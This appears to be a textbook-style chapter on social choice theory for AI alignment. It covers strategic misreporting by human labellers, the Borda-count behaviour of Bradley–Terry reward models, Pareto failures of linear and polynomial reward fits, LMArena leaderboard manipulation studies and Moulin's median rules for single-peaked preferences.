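| $a$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $b$ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The lie changes the rule's choice from $a$ to $b$, which raises labeller 1's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4, lowers labeller 2's from 1/2 to 0, and lowers the true total from 1 to 3/4. Maximising the sum is Pareto efficient at every profile, yet a party can gain by lying, so Pareto efficiency does not imply strategyproofness. The odd-number vote on the bike shed also shows this, but designers actually use sums.

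Labeller 1 truly prefers $b$ by 1/4 but claims to prefer it by 3/4, so it exaggerates the gap without misstating which action it prefers. With two actions, the rule picks $b$ if the gaps in its favour add up to more than the gaps against it. Labeller 2 prefers the other action by 1/2, so labeller 1 can get $b$ chosen by claiming any gap above 1/2. Reporting (3, 0), which triples labeller 1's true weights, also works and has the same effect as the designer counting labeller 1 three times.

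Stating a stronger preference gives a party more influence and carries no penalty, so each party has a reason to overstate. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single labeller who overstates can destroy almost all of the total reward.

### Caps, normalisation and the worst-off party

Limiting the strength of reports by requiring every weight vector to have length 1, as the true ones do, does not prevent this manipulation. The limit rules out (1, −1) and (3, 0), but labeller 1 can report (3/5, −4/5), which has length 1 and gives rewards of −0.1 to $a$ and 0.45 to $b$. With labeller 2's honest report, the totals are 0.4 for $a$ and 0.45 for $b$, so $b$ still wins.

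A stricter fix rescales each party's rewards so that its worst action counts as 0 and its best as 1. With two actions, this prevents the lie because every report becomes a vote. But the rule no longer accounts for how much each party has at stake, which was the appeal of summing rewards. Labeller 2 has twice as much at stake as labeller 1, yet their votes tie.

With three actions, a labeller can still gain by misstating the value of the middle one. Suppose labeller 1 values $x$, $y$ and $z$ at 1, 0.6 and 0, and labeller 2 values them at 0.5, 1 and 0. The totals are 1.5, 1.6 and 0, so $y$ wins. If labeller 1 reports 0 for $y$, the total for $y$ drops to 1 and $x$ wins, which gives labeller 1 a value of 1 instead of 0.6. Rescaling leaves this false report unchanged because it already runs from 0 to 1.

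Another rule maximises the reward of the worst-off party instead of the sum. This max-min rule satisfies weak Pareto, because an outcome that is better for everyone has a higher lowest reward, but it can violate strong Pareto. If only actions $c$ and $d$ from the earlier example are available, the lowest reward is 1/4 under both, so the rule may pick $c$ even though $d$ gives labeller 1 more and labeller 2 the same.

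Max-min is also manipulable, but here a party gains influence by appearing badly off. Kleine Buening and colleagues give labeller 2 weights of (1/2, 1/2), so that it values $a$ at 1/2 and $b$ at 3/8. If both labellers are honest, the lowest reward is 1/2 under $a$ and 3/8 under $b$, so the rule picks $a$. If labeller 1 again reports (1, −1), it appears to get nothing from $a$. The rule then picks $b$, which raises labeller 1's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4 and leaves labeller 2 worst off, with 3/8.

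None of these repairs makes exaggeration costly, which is what charging parties for their influence would do.

### When parties only hold beliefs about each other

Strategyproofness may be too strong a requirement, because a labeller who wants to lie rarely knows the other reports. A weaker condition, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that honest reporting maximise a party's expected reward, given its beliefs about the others and assuming they report honestly.

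Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, show that maximising the sum fails even this weaker condition. There are finitely many parties and outcomes, at least two of each. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, each party knows only its own, and there are no payments. The rule may use lotteries and respond to how strongly parties feel. The joint distribution of rewards must have a density and give some probability to every region of possible profiles, but rewards may be correlated across parties. Under these assumptions, a rule is ex ante Pareto efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible if and only if it is a dictatorship.

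A rule is ex ante efficient if, before anyone learns their own preferences, no other rule would give every party at least as high an expected reward and at least one party a higher one. Majority vote between two options fails this demanding standard. Suppose one of three labellers, chosen at random, values $b$ at 0.9 and $a$ at 0, while the other two value $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. Maximising the sum of these rewards selects $b$, which gives each labeller an expected reward of 0.9/3 = 0.3 beforehand. A majority vote selects $a$, which gives each an expected reward of only 0.2/3, or about 0.07, so all three would have preferred maximising the sum in advance. But if labellers may report any rewards between 0 and 1, each does best to report 1 for their favourite action and 0 for the other, and maximising the sum of the reports then chooses the same action as a majority vote.

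In the first of the proof's two steps, Kikuchi and Koriyama show that the ex ante efficient rules are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum of the parties' rewards. Each rule gives a list of expected rewards, one per party. Because rules can be mixed by lottery, these lists form a convex set, so for any efficient list there are weights under which no other list has a higher weighted total. A rule that maximises this expected total also maximises the weighted sum at almost every profile. Conversely, when the rewards have a density, ties have probability zero, so a rule that maximises a weighted sum gives the unique maximising list, and no other list can improve on it.

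They then show that some party has an incentive to exaggerate. Unless one party has all the weight, some party has a positive weight of at most one half. Suppose two parties have equal weight and one of them values the two options at 0.7 and 0.3. If it reports honestly, it wins only when the other party's preference for the opposite option is weaker than 0.4. If it reports 1 and 0, it wins whenever the opposing preference is weaker than 1. Each extra win is worth 0.4 to it, and the assumptions guarantee that such cases have positive probability. Reporting the extremes never hurts it, so honest reporting is not optimal. A party with more than half the weight might win regardless of what it reports, which is why the proof uses a party with at most half.

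Kikuchi and Koriyama point out that it is still not known how much of the total a truthful rule must give up. The theorem also assumes full support, which fails for linear rewards when there are more actions than features. The rewards for different actions then depend on one another, and most combinations of rewards cannot occur, so the theorem does not directly apply.

Kikuchi and Koriyama mention that Jackson and Sonnenschein found one way to avoid this result in 2007. If the same parties face many independent copies of a decision, a mechanism can link the copies and approximate any ex ante efficient rule. It limits how many strong claims each party can make, so a party that exaggerates on one decision has fewer left for the others.

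### Demonstrations with consequences

Exaggeration can also carry a cost when a system learns from what people do. In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person whose reward function it has to infer, for example from watching that person work. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the model to several people with different rewards. Each person gives demonstrations, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of the rewards it infers. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a later paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, write person $i$'s payoff as

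$$\beta\, R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\, R_i\big(g(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n)\big),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the person's demonstration, $g$ is the robot's procedure for turning demonstrations into behaviour, and $\beta$ measures how much the demonstration's own consequences matter to the person.

If $\beta$ is zero, a demonstration is only a message, so the familiar impossibility result applies again. Fickinger and colleagues use a theorem that Gibbard proved in 1978 for procedures that may use chance. It shows that if everyone always has a demonstration that is best whatever the others do, the procedure must be a random mixture of procedures that let one person choose and procedures limited to two outcomes.

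Manipulation is also easy to compute. A common method trains the robot to match the average features of the demonstrations. If one person wants the robot to score 6 on some feature and the only other demonstration scores 2, that person can give a demonstration that scores 10, because the average of 10 and 2 is 6. In the earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues tested a solver that computes such lies in a small grid world with three features. A person with weights (0.9, 1, 0) did best by being honest when the other person's weights were (1, 0, 0), but not when they were (0, 0, 1).

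Demonstrations may also have consequences. In that case, if each demonstration is a single action and rewards are whole numbers no greater than $M$, a person who demonstrates anything but a favourite action loses at least $\beta$ and can gain at most $M$ from the robot, so honesty is best under every procedure when $\beta > M$. If rewards need not be whole numbers, the threshold for $\beta$ is $M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and next-best rewards.

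Lower values of $\beta$ also discourage lying. Suppose three people each demonstrate one of three actions and the robot copies the most popular, breaking ties at random. One person values the actions at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the others demonstrate the second and third. If the first person honestly demonstrates the first action, all three tie, and the robot's choice is worth 1/3 to that person on average. Demonstrating the second action makes it win, which raises this value by 1/15 to 0.4, but the person loses 0.2$\beta$ from their own demonstration. The lie is therefore worthwhile only if $\beta$ is below 1/3. Among reward functions whose values add up to 1, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third are open to manipulation when $\beta = 0$ and a ninth when $\beta = 1$.

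Repetition has a similar effect, because each false demonstration reduces the demonstrator's own reward. In the earlier paper, people demonstrate for $T$ rounds each and the robot then acts once. For a person whose best action is worth 0.6 and whose next-best is worth 0.4, showing the best action in fewer than half the rounds is always a losing strategy once $T$ exceeds 6.

This protection is weakest when the robot's behaviour matters most. A system that learns from a few demonstrations and then acts for years has a very small $\beta$, and so does one trained by paid labellers, who usually aren't affected by the outputs they mark as better. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences for their writers.

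Honest demonstrations also leave out much of the information needed to maximise the sum of rewards. If two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle action has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person will demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot let people take turns choosing an action and reward each person only the first time they choose it. People who prefer rewards sooner will then choose actions in order of preference, which reveals their full rankings. The robot finally picks an action at random, favouring those that people chose early. The best possible total exceeds the expected total under this mechanism by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{m \log m}$, where $m$ is the number of actions.

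## Reward models fitted to pooled comparisons

In RLHF, labellers usually choose between two outputs and can't say how strongly they prefer one. They therefore can't manipulate the result by exaggerating, as they could if the rule summed reported rewards, but they can still lie about which output they prefer. Under certain conditions, the standard method of combining their choices is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule with well-known weaknesses.

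### From comparisons to Borda points

The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that outputs with higher rewards win more of their comparisons:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Two outputs with equal rewards each win half the time, and an output whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Developers pool the choices of all labellers and look for the rewards that make those choices most probable. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins, this means minimising the loss

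$$L(r) = \sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\, \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,r(b) - r(a)}\big).$$

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that rewards fitted to pooled comparisons rank outputs by Borda count, in which each labeller gives an output one point for every output they rank below it. The proof assumes that labellers compare all pairs equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the model can assign any reward to any output.

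At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The right-hand side is the number of Borda points that $a$ gets from an average labeller. Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if $a$ also competed against itself, turns the left-hand side into $G(r(a))$, where $G(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r(b))$ is the same increasing function for every output. An output with more points must therefore have a higher reward. If labellers compare some pairs more often than others, this function differs between outputs and the argument fails.

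Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this as part of a more general result about hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices therefore gives that information a low score, even though the students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

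Borda count can even disagree with both the majority and the average reward. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of labellers value $x$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Output $y$ is worth 3 to 90% of labellers and 1 to the rest, and $z$ is worth 2 to everyone. Output $x$ has the highest average value, at 6, and 60% of labellers prefer it to each alternative. But $x$ averages 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 points per labeller and $y$ averages 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so the fitted reward is highest for $y$.

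A different fitting method would not recover the average reward in every case. Suppose everyone values $a$ at 0, half the labellers value $b$ at 3, and the other half value it at −1. The average value of $b$ is 1. If the two groups valued $b$ at 1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1, but the comparisons would be the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of pooling on real data. They trained reward models on comparisons that used two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, with no indication of which criterion applied. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness labels gave the harmful answer a higher reward for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on the pooled labels. When the researchers trained a model to predict a range of rewards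 for each answer and scored answers by the low end of that range, the rate fell to 13.4%. This method helps when labels conflict, but it doesn't remove the incentive to give false ones.

### Lying under Borda count

Suppose three labellers rank four outputs. Labellers 1 and 2 rank them $a, b, c, d$, and labeller 3 ranks them $b, c, d, a$. If everyone is honest, $b$ beats $a$ by 7 points to 6. If labeller 1 instead reports $a, c, d, b$, then $b$ drops to 5 points and $a$ wins.

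| Output | Points, all honest | Fitted reward | Points after the lie | Fitted reward after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 6 | 0.84 | 6 | 0.37 |
| $b$ | 7 | 1.28 | 5 | 0 |
| $c$ | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| $d$ | 1 | −1.48 | 2 | −1.14 |

Only the differences between fitted rewards matter, so the table sets the reward for $c$ to 0. Labeller 1 gets its favourite output, $a$, instead of its second choice by changing two of its six comparisons ($b$ against $c$ and $b$ against $d$), neither of which involves $a$.

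The lie can backfire if labeller 2 also lies. With two false reports, $a$ and $c$ tie on 6 points. If the tie goes to $c$, the winner is an option that all three labellers truly rank below $b$. This can happen because Borda count is efficient only for the reported rankings.

Siththaranjan and colleagues base their warning about misreporting on the known weaknesses of Borda count. They did not observe labellers lying. Labellers also need settled preferences before they can gain by misstating them.

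### Unanimous preferences and linear rewards

Under the sampling assumptions above, an unrestricted reward model assigns $a$ a higher reward than $b$ whenever every labeller ranks $a$ above $b$, because each labeller gives $a$ at least one more point than $b$. The learned ranking therefore satisfies Pareto, which implies that the output with the highest reward satisfies weak Pareto. Fitting a reward model this way is thus another rule that is Pareto efficient but not strategyproof.

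A reward model has to score outputs that no labeller has seen, so it calculates rewards from features. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, in which the labellers' rewards and the fitted reward are all linear in those features. Each labeller submits a full ranking, and the rule must return a ranking that some list of weights can produce. This requirement may exclude most rankings. In an example from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, three outputs have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. Only two of the six possible orders are available, because the output with value 1 always comes second.

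The Borda ranking may therefore be unavailable. But any single labeller's ranking is available and respects every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues show that minimising the loss can still produce a ranking that violates a unanimous preference. Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses.

Their counterexample has six outputs: three that the labellers disagree about and a near copy of each. Everyone prefers one of the copies to its original, but the fitted reward ranks the original higher. *Axiom Satisfiability* notes that the published proof contains an incorrect list of weights, which is easy to correct.

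Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) report in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that one near copy is enough. We can use this smaller version to make the fitted reward highest for an output that everyone would trade for another. Let labellers 1 and 2 each have weights (1, 4), let labeller 3 have weights (−1, 0), and let $z'$ be the near copy of $z$.

| Output | Features | Reward to labellers 1 and 2 | Reward to labeller 3 | Borda points | Fitted linear reward |
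|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| $y$ | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 4 | 0.337 |
| $z$ | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 7 | 0.868 |
| $z'$ | (2.01, 0.995) | 5.99 | −2.01 | 4 | 0.870 |

All three labellers prefer $z$ to $z'$, and Borda count puts $z$ first by a wide margin. But minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over linear rewards gives weights of about (0.34, 0.19), which put $z'$ narrowly ahead. A system that picks the output with the highest fitted reward therefore violates weak Pareto.

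This happens because $z$ and $z'$ have almost the same features, so putting them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss. The features differ much more in each of the other five pairs, on which the labellers split two to one. The fitted model matches those splits as closely as it can and gets the order wrong on the only pair where all the labellers agree.

If all labellers agreed on everything, the fit could increase the weights without limit and get every comparison right. Disagreement prevents this, because very large gaps between rewards would give the minority's choices almost zero probability. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit on the weights to a budget that the fit spends on the comparisons that affect the loss most. They show that directly limiting the length of the weight vector can reverse a unanimous preference even with only one labeller.

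Labeller 1 can correct the mistake in the table by lying about the two outputs it likes least. If it claims to prefer $x$ to $y$, the fitted weight on the first feature becomes negative, and $z$ gets the highest reward. All three labellers prefer $z$ to the output chosen when they report truthfully, so the rule violates both Pareto efficiency and strategyproofness at this profile.

### Polynomials and small neural networks

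Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model doesn't solve this problem if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. In their construction, two labellers care only about having more of the first feature, and a third cares only about having more of the second. Two outputs are almost identical, but one has slightly more of both features, so everyone prefers it.

Among the remaining outputs, those with more of the first feature always have much less of the second. A reward that falls as the sum of the features rises best fits the labellers' choices between these outputs, but it puts the two similar outputs in the wrong order. For polynomials of degree $d$, the construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ outputs, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

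With few enough outputs, a flexible polynomial could give each one its own reward and so follow Borda count. The failure therefore depends on having many outputs relative to the model's flexibility. This seems a reasonable assumption for language models, which can produce far more responses than a reward model could score independently.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters must stay within a limit. They conjecture, but have not proved, that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They chose the outputs in these constructions to cause a failure, so the results don't measure how often trained reward models reverse a unanimous preference.

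In their paper, the voters can be principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of people. A Pareto violation then means a response can get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic. A principle can't gain from a lie, so strategyproofness matters here only if the people or systems applying the principles have their own interests.

### Remedies for the Pareto failures

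Ge and colleagues first tried penalising the reward model only when it disagrees with a majority. This ensures the fitted ranking agrees with every majority preference whenever a linear reward can do so. But they prove that no linear rule can guarantee Pareto efficiency for the learned ranking if it only uses the direction of each majority. Such a rule treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous one, so when it has to override some majorities, it may override a unanimous preference.

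Their solution starts from the Copeland score, the number of other outputs that an output beats by majority vote. The rule considers only linear rankings that respect all unanimous preferences. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the highest-scoring output that can go there. In the example with $z$ and $z'$, it returns the order $z, z', y, x$. The rule's only inputs are which preferences are unanimous and which output wins each majority vote, so developers could estimate them from a sample of comparisons.

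Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. Each comparison has a direction and a length, given by the difference between the two outputs' features. They prove that fitting a linear reward satisfies Pareto if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, and at least two labellers have different directions of preference. If the fitted weights violated a unanimous preference, one could turn them towards every labeller's weights at once. This would lower the loss for each labeller, so the original weights can't have been optimal.

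Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference. In the four-output example, this alone puts $z$ ahead of $z'$, though it doesn't guarantee Pareto in general. Making the directions uniform is harder and may mean reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. Uniform directions alone don't guarantee Pareto either, since Hollender and Kraiczy also give an example in which it fails when the lengths vary.

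*Axiom Satisfiability* proposes a small correction, called slack, to each output's linear reward:

$$r(c) = \theta \cdot \phi(c) + \varepsilon_c.$$

The method finds the smallest total slack that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as its treatment of voting cycles allows. In the four-output example, adding 0.003 to the reward for $z$ would be enough. The method works for any set of rankings, but a new response has no slack of its own, so only the linear part can score it. The paper therefore adds a second method that also penalises the linear part's mistakes. On a dataset of real preferences, the second method produced 16.12% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

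None of these remedies removes the incentive to lie. The Copeland-based rule and the reward with slack both put an output first if a majority ranks it first, so with three or more labellers neither rule is a dictatorship. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore implies that both rules are manipulable if labellers can report any strict ranking of at least three outputs.

Labellers can still manipulate the fitted reward when the data is uniform. Suppose two labellers have preferences that point in different directions on a circle. By symmetry, the Bradley–Terry fit lies halfway between them. If the system then picks the best point on the circle, a labeller can gain by exaggerating their direction, as under the halfway rule described earlier. Making learned rewards strategyproof requires a different kind of rule, such as taking the median of each feature's weight.

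### How far votes can move a leaderboard

Public leaderboards use the same fitting method to rank language models. On LMArena, for example, users enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers have a financial interest in the result, so they have a clearer motive to manipulate it than most paid labellers do.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured how far manipulation could change such a ranking. They used a public dataset of about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models and simulated the effect of adding votes, prompts or models.

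| Type of manipulation | Limit in the simulation | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic votes, chosen by recalculating the ranking each time | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Strategic votes, chosen by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Prompts that favour one model | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Extra copies of another model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Favourable prompts and extra copies together | Both limits | 45 places |

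Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, or 2% of the total. Up to 10,000 such votes could raise 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places. Even votes between two other models could help the favoured one, just as labeller 1 helped $a$ by misreporting its view of $b$. Models were easiest to raise when several others had slightly higher scores, since a small increase could then take them past the whole group.

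In the simulations, the manipulator is assumed to know which anonymous models it is judging. When Fleisig and colleagues tested this, they identified open-weight models with over 80% precision but were much less accurate with proprietary ones. Larger leaderboards are also harder to manipulate, because the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. LMArena's main text ranking has over 5 million votes, so at that rate a gain that takes 2,000 votes in the smaller dataset would take about 100,000.

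Adding models or choosing favourable prompts can change the ranking without anyone lying about their preferences. Suppose a new output joins the earlier Borda example, and labellers 1 and 2 rank it between $a$ and $b$ while labeller 3 ranks it last. The new output gives $a$ three more points and $b$ only one, so $a$ now wins by 9 points to 8. Strategyproofness would not prevent this because it concerns only false reports. In the simulations, adding ten copies of another model moved one model from 19th place to 4th, though gains of one to seven places were more typical.

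Fleisig and colleagues suggest verifying voters' identities, looking for people whose votes always help the same model, and stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting. To counter selective prompting, a leaderboard could group similar prompts and give each group equal weight. These measures hinder manipulation or help detect it, but someone who escapes detection can still gain from a false vote.

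They also tested a change to the fitting method that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It is based on a variant of Borda count in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. With this change, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and Nauru, another Pacific island state, uses the variant with fractions. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found effective strategic voting and strategic nomination of candidates in Kiribati. People tried the same tactics in Nauru, but with much less apparent success.

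## The median on a single scale

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that parties may rank outcomes in any order. When outcomes lie along a scale, such as the level of a tax or the temperature of an office, many orders are implausible. Someone whose ideal temperature is 21 degrees will normally prefer 19 to 17. Preferences are single-peaked if each party has one ideal point, its peak, and on each side of the peak prefers outcomes closer to it. A party may rank outcomes on opposite sides of its peak in either order, so a party with its peak at 0.4 may prefer 0.9 to 0.3.

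### Mean and median

Suppose three parties must agree on a point between 0 and 1, and their peaks are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The mean of the peaks, 0.5, is Pareto efficient because any lower outcome is worse for party 3 and any higher one is worse for party 1. In general, an outcome is efficient exactly when it lies between the lowest and highest peaks. Outside that range, every party prefers the nearer of those two peaks, so weak and strong Pareto coincide on this domain, as Weymark (2011) notes in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*.

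The mean always lies in the efficient range, but it is easy to manipulate. If party 2 reports 0.1 instead of 0.4, the mean becomes (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.4, which is what party 2 wants. The other two parties can also gain by exaggerating. None of these lies works if the rule picks the median report.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 (all honest) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.9 (party 1 lies) | 0.43 | 0.4 |
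| 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 (party 2 lies) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 1 (party 3 lies) | 0.53 | 0.4 |

No other lie helps, because an honest report already gives each party the best median it can obtain. With the others at 0.4 and 0.9, party 1 can move the median anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Its peak is 0.2, so it does best at 0.4. Party 3 can move the median anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 and also does best at 0.4. Party 2 already has its peak. Whatever the others report, the medians a party can obtain (its menu) form an interval, and honesty gives the party the point in that interval nearest its peak. Chen and Wang ruled out menus of this kind on a circle, as we saw.

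The median would also win a majority vote. Parties 2 and 3 prefer 0.4 to anything lower, and parties 1 and 2 prefer it to anything higher. Weymark credits the economist Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that this holds for any odd number of parties. The three-way voting cycle described earlier can't arise here because each of the three responses in it was somebody's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle one last.

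### Moulin's phantoms

The median is one of a large family of strategyproof rules. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask each party only for its peak. He showed that a rule of this kind is strategyproof and treats all parties alike exactly when it has the form

$$f(p_1, \dots, p_n) = \operatorname{med}(p_1, \dots, p_n, \alpha_0, \dots, \alpha_n),$$

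where $p_i$ is party $i$'s reported peak and the designer fixes the $n+1$ numbers $\alpha_k$ in advance. These numbers act as extra votes that never change, and economists call them phantoms.

A proof in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) shows where the phantoms come from. Let $\alpha_k$ be the outcome when $k$ parties report 1 and the rest report 0. At any other profile, a party whose peak is below the outcome can lower its report to 0, and a party whose peak is above it can raise its report to 1, without changing the outcome. The outcomes at the extreme profiles therefore determine the whole rule. The proof assumes that small changes in the reports never make the outcome jump. Under this assumption, the result holds even if the designer knows more about the parties, for example that they care only about distance from their peaks.

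With three parties there are four phantoms. If the designer puts all four at 0.95, they outnumber the three reports, so the outcome is 0.95 whatever the parties report. This constant rule violates weak Pareto because all three parties prefer 0.9 to 0.95.

Moulin's efficient rules have only $n-1$ phantoms. With two phantoms at 0.95, the five numbers are 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, and their median is 0.9. Phantoms can raise the outcome to the highest peak but not above it, because the real reports now outnumber them. With one phantom at 0 and the other at 1, the outcome is the median of the real reports. If both are at 0, the rule picks the lowest peak, and if both are at 1, it picks the highest.

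Even more rules are possible if they don't have to treat the parties alike. In the earlier count with two parties and three outcomes, only the two dictatorships were both strategyproof and efficient. If the outcomes lie on a scale and preferences are single-peaked, there are nine such rules. Each is determined by what it picks in the two profiles where the parties want opposite ends, and it can pick any of the three outcomes in each profile.

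Weymark proves that every strategyproof and efficient rule on this domain uses only the peaks. Someone who wants both properties therefore needs to ask each party only for its peak, a single number, and not how it compares outcomes on either side. Stanford's textbook recommends Moulin's theorem as a tool for designing systems that learn from human feedback, but the theorem applies only if preferences are single-peaked.

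The designer has less freedom when the parties choose an interval, such as the start and end of a meeting. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* considers parties who prefer one interval to another if both its endpoints are closer to their ideal ones. For an odd number of parties, the only strategyproof and efficient rule that asks for ideal intervals and treats everyone alike is to take the median start and the median end. For an even number, no such rule exists.

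### Why reaching every outcome is enough

For strategyproof rules on a single scale, being onto is again equivalent to being efficient. This follows from Moulin's formula. The outcome is the highest phantom when all parties report 1 and the lowest phantom when all report 0. An onto rule can reach both ends, so it must have a phantom at 0 and another at 1. These two cancel in the median, which leaves the $n-1$ phantoms of an efficient rule.

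The equivalence also holds for rules that treat parties differently, but the earlier proof for strict rankings doesn't carry over. That proof needs a ranking with $x$ first and $y$ second, which can't exist on a continuous scale because a party with its peak at $x$ prefers any point between $x$ and $y$ to $y$. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (De, Panda and Pramanik, 2026) uses a different argument in place of this step.

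Suppose an onto, strategyproof rule picked 0.1 when the peaks are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The parties' preferences then change, one at a time, to a preference that peaks at 0.2 and ranks everything below 0.2 above everything higher. After each change, the outcome must stay between 0.1 and 0.2, because otherwise the party whose preference changed would gain by submitting its old preference, which would restore 0.1. The outcome can't rise within that range either, because the party would then have gained by submitting the new preference while it still held the old one. The outcome is therefore still 0.1 when all peaks are at 0.2. But an onto, strategyproof rule must pick a peak that everyone shares, by the same chain of reports as before, so it can't have picked 0.1 originally. The same argument in reverse rules out outcomes above the highest peak.

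### Parties who do not care

De and colleagues then let parties be indifferent between all outcomes, as someone who abstains might be. In this setting, a strategyproof rule can be onto without being efficient. In their example, the rule picks party 1's peak if party 1 has one. If party 1 is indifferent, the rule picks 0 when party 2 prefers 0 to 1, and picks 1 otherwise.

This rule is onto because party 1 can obtain any outcome. It is strategyproof because party 1 gets its peak or is indifferent, and party 2 has at most a choice between 0 and 1. Suppose party 2's peak is 0.5, it prefers 1 to 0, and everyone else is indifferent. The rule picks 1, although 0.5 would be better for party 2 and no worse for anyone else.

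This violates only strong Pareto. An indifferent party can't be strictly better off, so weak Pareto rules out no outcome at such a profile. When nobody is indifferent, the proof above applies. An onto, strategyproof rule therefore still satisfies weak Pareto on the larger domain.

To restore strong Pareto, De and colleagues require that no single party or pair of parties can change its reports so that one member gains and none loses. The example fails this test because party 1 could claim a peak of 0.5 to help party 2. With at least three parties, the only onto rules that pass are those they call target rules with a default. Such a rule picks a fixed target whenever the target lies between the lowest and highest peaks, and otherwise picks the peak nearest the target. If everyone is indifferent, it picks a fixed default. In the running example, the rule picks 0.5 if the target is 0.5, and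 0.2 if the target is 0.1.

This is a severe restriction, because it rules out the plain median. Suppose two parties have peaks of 0.2 and 0.9 and a third is indifferent. The third party can make either peak the median by claiming it as its own. The outcome when the third party is honest can't match both peaks, so at least one of the other two would benefit if the third party claimed their peak instead.

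### Dividing a budget

When a group divides money between two projects, the share for the first project is a point on a single scale, and Moulin's rules apply directly. With three or more projects, the median shares may not add up to the whole budget. For example, if three people each want all the money to go to a different project, every median is 0.

*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each party reports an ideal split and dislikes any other split in proportion to its total absolute distance from that ideal. If the ideal is (0.8, 0.2, 0), the distance to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4. The paper credits Goel and colleagues with showing that a rule that minimises the sum of the parties' distances, and so maximises total welfare, is strategyproof and efficient if it breaks ties suitably.

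Even with two parties and two projects, the way a rule breaks ties can affect whether a party gains by misreporting. If the parties want 0.2 and 0.6 for the first project, every share in between gives the same total distance. If the rule picks the midpoint, 0.4, the second party can raise the share to its ideal 0.6 by reporting 1. If the rule instead picks the tied split closest to even, the first project gets 0.5 whether the second party reports 0.6 or 1.

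Maximising a sum of reported rewards invites exaggeration, as found earlier, but minimising total distance on this scale does not, because parties report only what they want and the designer's distance formula fixes how strongly they want it. For example, with peaks at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, party 3 can report 1 instead of 0.9. This adds 0.1 to its distance from every outcome below 0.9, so it doesn't affect how those outcomes compare, and the median, 0.4, still has the smallest total distance.

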